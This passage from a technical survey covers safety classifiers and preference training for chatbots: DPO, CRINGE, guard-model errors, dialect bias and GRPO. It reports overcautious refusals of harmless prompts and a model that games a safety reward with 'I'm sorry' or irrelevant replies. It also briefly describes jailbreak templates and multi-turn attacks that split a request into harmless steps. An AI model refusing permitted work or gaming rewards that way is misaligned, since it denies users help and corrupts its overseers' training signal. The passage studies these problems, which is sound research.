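The third row shows the direct test of classifier-chosen safety negatives, and the method failed. The classifier found the unsafe replies and CRINGE penalized them, but the model was about as unsafe as before and often incoherent. Xu and colleagues think the model lacked good examples for sensitive subjects, since the loss only penalizes bad replies. That fits the weakness described earlier, that CRINGE takes the substitute for a bad token from the model's own predictions.

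The method that worked came from *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. It replaces unsafe replies in the training data with a stock reply, so that the model learns to change the subject by itself. When there was only one stock reply, the model used it everywhere. Xu and colleagues fixed this by varying the wording, mentioning the topic at hand, and adding the stock replies as negatives in safe conversations. The most useful negatives in this experiment were therefore these stock replies, which are harmless but don't belong in safe conversations.

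The near-perfect scores are somewhat weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the classifier that scored the replies also picked out the unsafe ones for training, and it nearly always passes a change of subject. These results also may not carry over to BlenderBot 3x, since the description of the 175-billion-parameter model's training doesn't mention stock replies.

### How direct preference optimization works

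Newer safety training mostly compares two whole replies to the same request. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the statistics behind it. Suppose every reply $y$ to a message $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

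$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right)$$

The older approach first fits a reward model to such comparisons. It then trains the chatbot $\pi$ to earn a high reward, with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting away from a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible chatbot under this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

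Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both replies and cancels in the difference. DPO puts the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the chatbot directly, with no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

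Here $y_w$ is the chosen reply, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $m$ is the margin between them.

Take the four replies to the dishonest shopper. The honest one has the highest prosociality score, 0.95, and the approving one the lowest, 0.08, so they become the chosen and the rejected reply. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.15 and 0.50. Before training, the chatbot equals the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training doubles the honest reply's probability to 0.30 and halves the approving one's to 0.25. With $\beta$ at 0.1,

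$$m = 0.1 \times \left(\log 2 - \log 0.5\right) = 0.139, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = 0.626$$

The loss has hardly moved, and training continues to push almost as hard as at the start.

DPO uses only the order of the two replies, not their prosociality scores. A pair that scored 0.51 and 0.49 would count as much as this one, although the classifier could easily have ranked those two replies the wrong way round.

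The loss can also fall while the honest reply becomes less likely. If its probability drops from 0.15 to 0.10 and the approving reply's drops from 0.50 to 0.10, the margin is 0.120 and the loss is 0.635. The lost probability goes to other replies, which might be evasive, insulting or nonsensical.

DPO treats improbable negatives differently than unlikelihood training and CRINGE do. It pushes down each token of the rejected reply as reversing the ordinary loss would, with strength $1-p$, but multiplies that push by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. This multiplier shrinks as the margin $m$ grows, but at the start it is the same for every pair, so even a reply the chatbot would never write gets a strong push. Off-policy negatives can therefore have a real effect under DPO, but they also risk the squeezing effect described earlier.

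### From scores to pairs

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical method. For each prompt, the fine-tuned model writes four replies, and a larger language model judges them, scoring replies to safety prompts from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form a pair, with the highest as the chosen reply and the lowest as the rejected one. The developers discard a pair if one reply is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the model might otherwise learn to write longer or shorter replies instead of safer ones.

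As in Das and Srihari's ranking, the lowest-scoring reply may still be harmless. Using an absolute label avoids this problem but may leave some prompts without a pair.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a way to train reward models using absolute labels. Five open models answer harmful prompts, sometimes with jailbreak templates added to provoke bad answers, and the replies that a safety classifier marks as unsafe become the rejected ones. For harmless prompts, the rejected replies are needless refusals. Like the misplaced stock replies in BlenderBot 3x, these refusals are used to teach the model when not to be cautious.

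### Whose replies go into the pair?

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, studied where the replies should come from. They took six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and fine-tuned each on general and safety data. They then ran DPO with 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a collection of mostly risky questions with human labels, varying only the source of the two replies and how they were ranked. They tested each model on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored 5. The averages over the six models are calculated from the published figures.

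| Chosen reply | Rejected reply | Successful attacks, average | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human-preferred reply in SafeRLHF | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Written by a larger model | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Written by GPT-4o | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best of six similar models, by reward model | Worst of the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
| Human-labelled pair from SafeRLHF | From the same pair | 26% | 4–41% |
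| Best of eleven models, by reward model | Worst of the same eleven | 22% | 4–39% |
| Model's own best, by reward model | Model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |

The model learned best in the bottom row, where both the chosen and rejected replies were its own. This doesn't show that a model's own bad replies make better negatives than replies from another source, because the rejected replies in the three worst rows are also on-policy, meaning they come from the model in training. Those rows differ from the bottom row in the chosen reply.

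Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learns to recognize a reply's author. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen replies, the training loss fell to almost zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could tell chosen from rejected replies almost perfectly. A model can then satisfy DPO by sounding more like GPT-4o, without learning what is harmful. For one model, they tried to remove the obvious clues by matching the replies' length and relevance and cleaning up the formatting. The attack rate stayed between 49% and 60%, compared with 51% before, so the clue must be subtler.

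The rows also differ in whether a reward model ranks the replies. In the three worst rows, the chosen reply is determined by who wrote it, and nothing checks that it is safer. The last two rows both use the reward model, so the gap between them, 22% against 14%, is a better measure of how much the source of the replies matters. That gap varies a lot between models. For Qwen2-7B the rates are 30% and 27%, a difference of three requests in a hundred.

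An older measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase, gives the opposite order. By that measure, the average attack success rate is 36% after training on the eleven-model pool and 54% after training on the model's own replies. GPT-4o's judgment is probably more reliable, since a model can refuse without using a stock phrase, but the result depends heavily on the judge.

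Models trained with the different recipes all scored about the same on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. However, Wang and colleagues ran those tests on separate models trained on general prompts, and they didn't check whether the safety-trained models refused harmless requests. Their full safety results also leave out the models' results before DPO, so readers can rank the recipes but can't tell how much any of them helped.

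The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), from the model's developers, supports the same conclusion for the chosen replies in safety pairs. It compares refusals written by people with refusals the model produced under a special instruction, and the developers adopted the model's own. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues, whose method sorts candidates by harm before pairing them, suggest why a refusal from another source might fit the model badly. Llama-3-8B had a loss of 6.74 on a fixed refusal, close to its loss of 7.09 on an arbitrary sentence, but a loss of 1.23 on a natural explanation of what was wrong with the request.

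### Turning helpful but harmful replies into negatives

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that safety labels on negatives matter. Its method swaps the two replies in a pair if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 SafeRLHF pairs, with labels for which reply was more helpful and whether each was safe.

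For pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, the loss also includes a safety margin $\Delta$, making it $-\log \sigma(m - \Delta)$. With $\Delta$ at 10, the gradient with respect to $m$ starts nearly twice as large as in plain DPO and barely shrinks as the model improves. With $\Delta$ at 50, the model became less helpful.

One especially informative control removes every pair whose preferred reply is unsafe, then runs ordinary DPO without swapping the replies in any pair. Separate models scored the answers for harm and for helpfulness, on a scale where the starting model gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness alone gets 10.

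| Training | Harmless replies | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful reply chosen | 38.6% | 10.0 |
| The same, unsafe preferred replies removed | 50.5% | 9.0 |
| The same, with the safety margin | 62.1% | 8.8 |
| DPO, safer reply chosen | 76.8% | 1.0 |
| The same, with the safety margin | 93.9% | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO, with the safety margin | 97.2% | 4.9 |

The third and last rows have the same loss and margin. SafeDPO's data differ only by the swapped pairs, in which annotators had found the unsafe reply more helpful. Restoring those pairs, with the unsafe reply now rejected, raised the harmless share by 35 points. These negatives are attractive answers, much like "That's a good idea" for the shopper. Each swapped pair also adds a safe reply to imitate and some extra training, so the negatives don't account for all of the 35 points. Still, training against bad examples clearly worked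 much better than deleting them. Models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters reached harmless rates between 95.5% and 97.9%.

SafeDPO made the model's answers safer but less helpful. Five people rated answers to 100 questions. They judged 43% of the starting model's answers safe and 87% helpful, compared with 94% safe and 50% helpful for SafeDPO. Part of the drop in helpfulness was intended, because the raters had to ignore morality when they judged helpfulness, so clear instructions for a crime could count as helpful. But SafeDPO also refused 12.4% of the harmless questions in a test of excessive caution, while the filter-only control refused 0.4%.

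Kim and colleagues also report helpfulness scores from a grader closely related to the models used to train SafeRLHF, a reinforcement-learning method. SafeRLHF scored 10 and SafeDPO scored 1.3, but human raters found the two equally helpful.

### Perfect training scores and no refusals

The least encouraging result concerns a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) reports that three attempts to make two generations of the model refuse harmful requests with DPO all failed. The first used off-policy pairs from an existing collection. The second used on-policy pairs, with the model's own harmful answer as the rejected reply and a good refusal as the chosen one. The third used about 28,400 off-policy pairs from other developers, along with a second dataset.

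In the second attempt, the model learned to order almost every training pair correctly, and the average margin reached 1.03. It then refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The DPO formula explains how both can be true. The chosen replies contributed 0.85 to the margin, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 this means that a typical refusal became

$$e^{0.85/0.1} = e^{8.5} \approx 4{,}900$$

times as likely as before. A refusal that started at one in a billion would then appear about once in 200,000 replies. DPO rewards the change relative to the reference, whereas a user sees only the replies that are likely in absolute terms. Menezes and colleagues draw the practical lesson that developers should test what the model actually writes and distrust the training scores.

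After ordinary fine-tuning on 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful answers and general text, the second-generation model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests, up from 1–3%. It also wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 acceptable ones. Like BlenderBot 3x, the model needed explicit examples of what to say.

Fine-tuning isn't always enough, though. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) pairs a safer model's replies with the original model's. In its tests, fine-tuning alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, while DPO alone made the model safer but its writing worse. Using the two in sequence gave the best result.

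DPO may often fail to change the first few words of a reply. A refusal and a compliant answer usually differ from the start, but DPO spreads its training signal over every token. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) tests a variant that concentrates on the early tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on SafeRLHF data answered 45.2% of AdvBench requests safely with plain DPO and 82.1% with the variant. Another remedy is to order the training pairs by difficulty. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* and matched the usual level of safety with 75% of the data.

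### What does the classifier itself add?

To isolate the classifier's effect, an experiment has to keep the replies and the loss the same and change only the labels. The main preference studies don't do this. SafeDPO used safety labels that came with the dataset, so its results show what good labels can do but not how much worse a classifier's mistakes would make the model. Wang and colleagues do compare human labels with a reward model's, but on different replies.

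BlenderBot 3x comes closer. When Xu and colleagues trained the small model directly on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, 85.1% of its replies were good. When they first trained a reward model on those reactions and then used it to label all the bot's replies, the share rose to 89.5%. Adding crowdworker judgments and safety data to the reward model's training raised it to 90.4%. So the classifier helped, mostly by extending a few unreliable labels to many replies. But these percentages measure general quality, as scored by a reward model, and the 90.4% version was less safe than the untouched model in the most adversarial conversations.

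Das and Srihari still provide the closest test for safety. When they removed the prosociality score from the ranking used to train their small chatbot, the share of flagged replies changed little. In a comparable test on a large assistant, researchers would have people and a classifier label the same sampled replies, train one copy of the model on the pairs from each set of labels, and have independent judges assess the two copies' replies.

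## How far can the classifier's scores be trusted?

A classifier's mistakes affect both the replies users see and what a model learns. Dinan and colleagues compared three scoring tools on 500 messages from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, the conversations in which crowdworkers provoked chatbots. Precision is the share of flagged messages that people had labelled unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe messages that the tool flagged. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

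| Tool | Precision | Recall | Unsafe messages flagged, of 217 | Safe messages flagged, of 283 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 93.75% | 6.91% | 15 | 1 |
| Safety classifier | 70.39% | 49.31% | 107 | 45 |
| Perspective API | 82.42% | 34.56% | 75 | 16 |

Every tool missed more than half of the unsafe messages. If a developer used the safety classifier to label training examples, about 30% of the negatives would be mistakes, because 45 of the 152 messages it flagged were safe. The share would be higher in ordinary chat, where harm is rarer. Of the 348 messages it passed, 110 were unsafe, and the CRINGE loop would train the model to imitate them. Dinan and colleagues suggest choosing the tool with the highest recall to keep a chatbot's own replies safe, and favouring precision when looking for abusive users, to avoid false accusations. Training needs both high recall and high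 precision, because the model learns from missed harm as well as from false alarms.

Guard models have improved since then, but they still make many mistakes. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which introduces its own guard model, reports average F1 scores between 56.8 and 80.5 for other developers' guards on English replies. On SafeRLHF, the dataset used in several of the preference experiments, those guards scored 42.5 to 70.5. The paper's own model scored 95.4 on SafeRLHF but did no better than the best of the other guards on two of the other three benchmarks, so it may have learned SafeRLHF's standard of harm more than a general one.

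### Agreeing with an abusive message

When Dinan and colleagues told the chatbot DialoGPT that lower-class people are ignorant, it answered, "I don't know why you're being downvoted. It's true." That reply isn't offensive by itself. They sent several chatbots 510 such statements and tried three automatic ways to detect agreement. For DialoGPT, a sentiment analyser counted 76% of the replies as agreement, a search for replies without negations counted 4%, and a safety classifier given the whole exchange flagged 72%. The negation search failed because DialoGPT often began with "I don't know why" and then agreed.

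Three of the researchers also judged 75 replies themselves. They mostly gave the same answers but decided that they had asked the wrong question, because a reply such as "I'm not sure what you mean by that" can be a weak answer to an insult without endorsing it.

As with the shopper, a reranker that ignores the context may choose this kind of agreement. In training, a reply wrongly labelled as good teaches the model to agree with that kind of message in particular, because the training loss depends on the user's message even though the label doesn't.

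A classifier given the request as well as the reply misses fewer harmful replies but wrongly flags more safe ones. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test for Southeast Asian languages, measured this on replies to harmful requests. The best classifier missed 16% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 4% of safe ones when given the request, compared with 26% and 1% without it. Its score partly reflects the request rather than the reply, so a good refusal can look harmful. This matters less for reranking, because all the candidates answer the same request, which should raise their harm scores by similar amounts. With a fixed threshold, however, this bias can get a good refusal blocked or used as a negative training example.

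General-purpose guards also do poorly on the milder wrongdoing in ProsocialDialog. Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice*, built a guard from labelled examples in that dataset that reached an F1 of 91%. LlamaGuard, Meta's general safety classifier, scored 25 points lower, and keyword matching 43 points lower.

### Harm spread over several turns

A user can split a forbidden request into questions that are each harmless. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) tested guards on 750 conversations that gradually become harmful and 222 ordinary ones, each with three user messages. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

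Small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard both scored close to 1 on artificial conversations. On human-written ones, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and Llama Guard 3 only 0.695. The harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so differences in topic or style may have made the task easier. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case of this in the benchmark CoSafe, where every harmful conversation has three user messages and every harmless one has a single message, so a program that only counts messages gets a perfect score.

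Results are much worse on *AgentHazard* (2026), which splits harmful jobs for computer-using agents into steps. No guard flagged more than 5% of the jobs from the first step alone. Given every step, the best guard flagged 27%, and the largest Qwen3Guard flagged 16%. The test uses instructions to agents, not chatbot replies, but the results show that a good score on one multi-turn test may not carry over to another.

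Longer context can also cause false alarms. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) studied a detector that compares the gradient an input produces in a language model with a typical "unsafe" gradient. Its AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were artificial and 0.76 when they came from WildChat, a collection of real chats. A threshold set on the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the harmless real ones. The detector worked best on real chats when it read one turn at a time.

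A reranker that scores each reply separately can't catch harm spread across a conversation, because every reply may be acceptable on its own. Even when a guard correctly flags the whole conversation, it is hard to decide which replies to label as negatives. If a developer labels all of them, the model learns to avoid harmless answers, such as an explanation of basic chemistry. If the developer labels only the last reply, the model learns nothing about the answers that led up to it.

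### Harmless replies about sensitive subjects

In a friendly test conversation, BlenderBot said it preferred whiskey to wine, and the safety classifier flagged the reply. That classifier had learned to detect remarks that are "not OK" to send to a stranger online, and Dinan and colleagues suspect it reacted to the mention of alcohol. Perspective flagged a reply in which another version of BlenderBot said it had never seen clowns in person.

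Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested more recent systems on harmless texts that resembled hate speech and hateful texts that contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Some of the harmless texts, for example, quoted a hateful remark in order to condemn it. The last column gives the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one.

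| System, on English texts | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |

Individual human annotators scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. PolyGuard flagged the most harmless texts but also ranked the texts best, so much of its error comes from the threshold. It could still be a useful reranker, though it would be a poor filter at that threshold. The guards were designed to judge requests to an assistant, so this test falls outside their intended use. Two of the study's three authors work for a company that builds competing safety systems.

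The small Qwen3Guard flagged about two thirds of the texts that quoted or mentioned hate to oppose it. A reranker with this weakness may prefer vague replies to ones that object to hate, as with Prost's objections to toxic comments. If an objection is used as a negative example, training makes the model less likely to object to similar messages, and this effect remains after the developer replaces the faulty classifier.

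### What people found after detoxification

The problem grows as a model gets safer. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by removing toxic documents from its training data, steering its text away from toxicity as it wrote, and filtering its output. The filter sampled up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low.

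"Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models" reports how often at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective, a toxicity classifier. This happened for 44% of prompts with the original model, 5% with the output filter, and 1% when the training data was also heavily filtered. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but after the strongest interventions they considered most of the texts that scored above 0.75 harmless. The interventions had removed much of the real toxicity, so the classifier's errors made up more of the texts it still scored as toxic. Among the flagged texts from the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

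Further training against such scores could therefore teach a model to avoid the subject without making it less abusive. A developer who collects negative examples from an already safe model faces this risk, because the few replies the classifier flags may include harmless ones such as "Many gay couples adopt".

### Dialects and identity terms

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested what detoxification does to harmless text. They gave GPT-2 the first halves of tweets in African-American English and in what they call White-Aligned English. One of their four detoxification methods was best-of-10 with a toxicity classifier. Crowdworkers found that all four methods reduced toxicity, but quality was consistently lower after prompts in African-American English. The models were especially likely to change the subject.

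Two biases in the training data explain much of this. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse. A lot of real abuse also mentions minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the names of these groups as evidence of harm. Stronger detoxification widened the gap between the dialects.

In reranking, a reply in the user's own dialect can lose to one that sounds more standard. Training the model to avoid replies the classifier marks as harmful makes the model itself worse at the dialect. Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect when they used Perspective to filter training data. The model's loss rose more on tweets in African-American English than on those in White-Aligned English, and more on text about actresses than on text about male actors.

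Loss is a poor way to detect the same bias in a reranker or filter. Suppose a filter accepts every possible reply with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Filtering can then make a reply at most $1/\epsilon$ times less likely. If the reply has $n$ tokens, its loss per token rises by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

A filter that accepted replies about actresses only once in 100 tries could make such replies nearly 100 times rarer. The loss on a 100-token reply would rise by at most 0.046, from about 3.4, so developers have to check which replies get through.

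A biased classifier can also exaggerate a model's faults. Welbl and colleagues trained a model on heavily filtered data. For 22% of prompts in African-American English, it produced at least one continuation that Perspective classified as toxic, compared with 14% of prompts in White-Aligned English. Human raters found no clear difference between the two.

Reward models, which are often used to choose the replies for preference training, have a similar bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched human preferences less well on texts in African-American English than on mainstream English versions, with accuracy about 4% lower on average. The models also often preferred the mainstream versions. If such a model is used to choose the pairs for DPO, a good reply in African-American English could become the rejected one.

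In some languages, guards miss too much harmful text instead. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 8.6% of implicit hate in English, but 63.4% in Arabic and 77.1% in Hindi written in Latin letters. Sabadin and colleagues found that the larger guards ranked texts much better than the small one in nine of eleven languages, but hardly better in these two. A training loop that relied on such a guard would treat many hateful replies in those languages as good examples.

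### When a classifier grades its own choices

A classifier rates nearly all the replies it helped to choose as harmless, as in the CRINGE test. Another classifier trained on the same data is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

Suppose classifier A approves 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. Classifier B, trained on the same data as A, normally catches 70% of harmful replies but only 20% of those that A misses. A marks none of the 1,000 replies as harmful, and B marks 20, or 2%. Correcting for B's usual recall of 70% raises the estimate to only 2.9%, far below the true rate of 10%.

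A judge can also be systematically wrong while agreeing with a better judge most of the time. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges of jailbreak attempts. One agreed with a frontier model on nearly four fifths of the replies but counted less than a twentieth as many successful attacks as the frontier model did. It misclassified harmful answers as evasive, particularly when the request was framed as fiction or as a question about the past.

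For example, suppose 21 of 100 replies comply with a harmful request. If the small judge labels 20 of them evasive and labels the other 80 replies correctly, it agrees with the better judge on 80% of the replies but counts one success instead of 21. Publishing the number of replies under each label would make the error easier to notice.

### Human raters, separate judges and new kinds of harm

Human judgment is the best available check, but people disagree about toxicity. Welbl and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In Sabadin and colleagues' French tests, annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless texts hateful. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that many of its guard's apparent errors came from debatable human labels, although developers have an incentive to interpret their own model's errors that way. Raters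 who don't see the whole conversation or don't know the dialect may also repeat the classifier's mistakes.

A separate classifier can judge the replies more cheaply, but it needs to be trained on different data. To avoid using Perspective for both output filtering and evaluation, Welbl and colleagues used a filter trained on Civil Comments, another collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. The two classifiers probably still shared some biases. Meade and colleagues judged their chatbots with a safety classifier, Perspective and a word list. Only the safety classifier takes the conversation as input, which is a good reason for the human comparisons they also ran.

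Researchers can also leave one kind of harm out of a classifier's training and test whether the classifier still recognizes it. The gradient detector shows why this is useful. It separated human-written jailbreaks from artificial harmless conversations almost perfectly, but it scored successful attacks generated with a method called Crescendo no higher than harmless conversations. Such tests cover only the harms that researchers thought to leave out. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used Llama Guard 4 as its only judge for every model. This makes the comparison consistent, but any kind of harm that Llama Guard 4 misses is absent from all the results.

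### The cost of false alarms

A chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject can score well for safety while being of little use. In August 2026, Jordan's *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* measured how often current assistants refuse prompts that only look harmful. Its table separates Claude Opus 5's own refusals from prompts that Anthropic's classifier blocked, but leaves out the rarer blocks for other models.

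| Assistant | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, model refused | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, classifier blocked | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

These assistants make few mistakes on the older XSTest but still struggle with the two newer tests. Their prompts were chosen to provoke mistakes, so mistakes are much rarer in ordinary use. In Anthropic's earlier trial on real traffic, for example, one query in 2,000 was refused.

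The classifier blocked 17.4% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard and 16.3% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT. Its blocks made up almost three quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, while on StrongREJECT Opus 5 itself refused another 80.8% of the prompts. The classifier probably targets a few dangerous subjects rather than harm in general.

People with legitimate reasons to discuss dangerous subjects can be affected far more. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research prompts in 91.7% of trials, though the test had only 12 such prompts. Mistral Large 3 refused in 0.6% of trials across the whole benchmark, but some of those prompts were not harmless, so a low refusal rate isn't proof of good judgment.

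Classifiers that catch similar shares of harmful questions can differ in how often they raise false alarms. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), Llama-Guard-3-1B and ShieldGemma-2B each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but they also blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of harmless clinical questions, respectively. Blocking a question also prevents the assistant from explaining its objection or suggesting something safer.

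Evasive replies can also leave out safety advice. In one dialogue from *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests conversations about images, a user asked for general safety checks, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to give concrete guidance because it had too little visual evidence.

Developers can correct such mistakes more easily in a filter or reranker than in a model trained on the classifier's labels. If a filter or reranker is too cautious, they can change its threshold or weight without changing the model. Developers whose model has learned to be evasive from false alarms have to find the mislabelled examples and retrain it.

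## What happens when unsafe replies are rarely sampled?

A classifier can only reorder replies that the chatbot has already written. If all of those replies are safe, even a perfect classifier can't find an unsafe one to train against.

How often this happens depends on the probability $p$ that a single reply is unsafe and on the number of candidates $N$. Each candidate is safe with probability $1-p$. If the candidates are independent, all of them are safe with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of drawing at least one unsafe candidate is

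$$1-(1-p)^N$$

Das and Srihari use at most 12 negatives per conversation when they train their small models. Suppose the chatbot had to supply all 12 itself. The first two rates in the table come from BlenderBot 3. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of its replies inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.6% in ordinary ones. The third is an invented rate for a much safer model.

| Chance that a reply is unsafe | Pools of 12 with at least one unsafe reply | Conversations needed for 1,000 unsafe replies |
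|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 25% | about 3,500 |
| 0.6% | 7% | about 14,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | about 830,000 |

At the lowest rate, the chatbot has to write about 10 million replies to produce 1,000 unsafe ones. Drawing more candidates per conversation reduces the number of conversations needed, but not the total number of replies.

The percentages in the middle column are probably too high, because candidates for the same message tend to be safe or unsafe together. Suppose each candidate has a 60% chance of being unsafe for 1% of messages, and no chance for the rest. The average rate is still 0.6%, but only about 1% of pools contain an unsafe reply. The chatbot produces as many negatives in total, but they are all replies to that 1% of messages.

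### Training uses up its own supply

The better a round of training works, the fewer unsafe replies the model produces for the next round to use as negatives. The classifier judged 5.5% of the replies to toxic prompts unsafe after one round of the CRINGE loop, and 0.1% after two rounds. On similar prompts, a third round would need 55 times as many replies as the second to collect the same number of negatives.

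When none of the candidates is unsafe, the lowest-ranked one is still used as a negative example. If there are 12 candidates and 0.6% of replies are unsafe, the negative example is a safe reply at least 93% of the time, even with a perfect classifier.

When all the candidate replies are safe, their order depends on something other than safety. If their prosociality scores all fall between 0.93 and 0.97, Das and Srihari's product of scores orders them mostly by word overlap, because the prosociality scores differ by only about 4%. If the developer ranks by the classifier alone, the order may depend on whether a reply mentions alcohol. Learning from a noisy ranking teaches the chatbot to avoid harmless replies at random, though ranking by quality can still improve it.

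*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to build preference pairs only from prompts whose sampled replies vary enough in safety or helpfulness. But a prompt can qualify on helpfulness alone, so if a chatbot is almost always safe, most of the remaining pairs would teach it to be more helpful.

### When equal rewards give no signal

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ replies to one prompt, gives each a reward $r_i$, and compares it with the rest of the group:

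$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Replies with above-average rewards have a positive advantage $A_i$, and training makes them more likely. Below-average replies have a negative advantage, so they are the negatives, and training makes them less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

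Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, calculate how often a group contains both safe and unsafe replies:

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe replies is 99% when half of replies are unsafe, but only 4.7% when $p$ is 0.006. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the problem grows during training, as more prompts earn the maximum reward for every reply. According to *NGRPO* (2025), a variant called DAPO discards groups in which every reply earns the same reward. This makes the updates more stable, but the program still has to generate the discarded replies. If 0.6% of replies were unsafe, it would sample about 21 groups for each one it could use.

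The reward can reach its maximum quickly. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports early runs that trained a reasoning model only on harmful prompts with a safety reward. The reward soon stopped rising and the replies became much shorter, because a model can get the maximum safety reward by replying with "I'm sorry" or an irrelevant remark.

A group also gives no signal when all of its replies are unsafe. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary experiments, half of the groups of eight replies were entirely unsafe. GRPO can't distinguish these from entirely safe groups, because the advantages are zero in both. Developers often add a bonus for varied output, but when the rewards in a group are equal, this bonus can end up only making the unsafe replies more varied.

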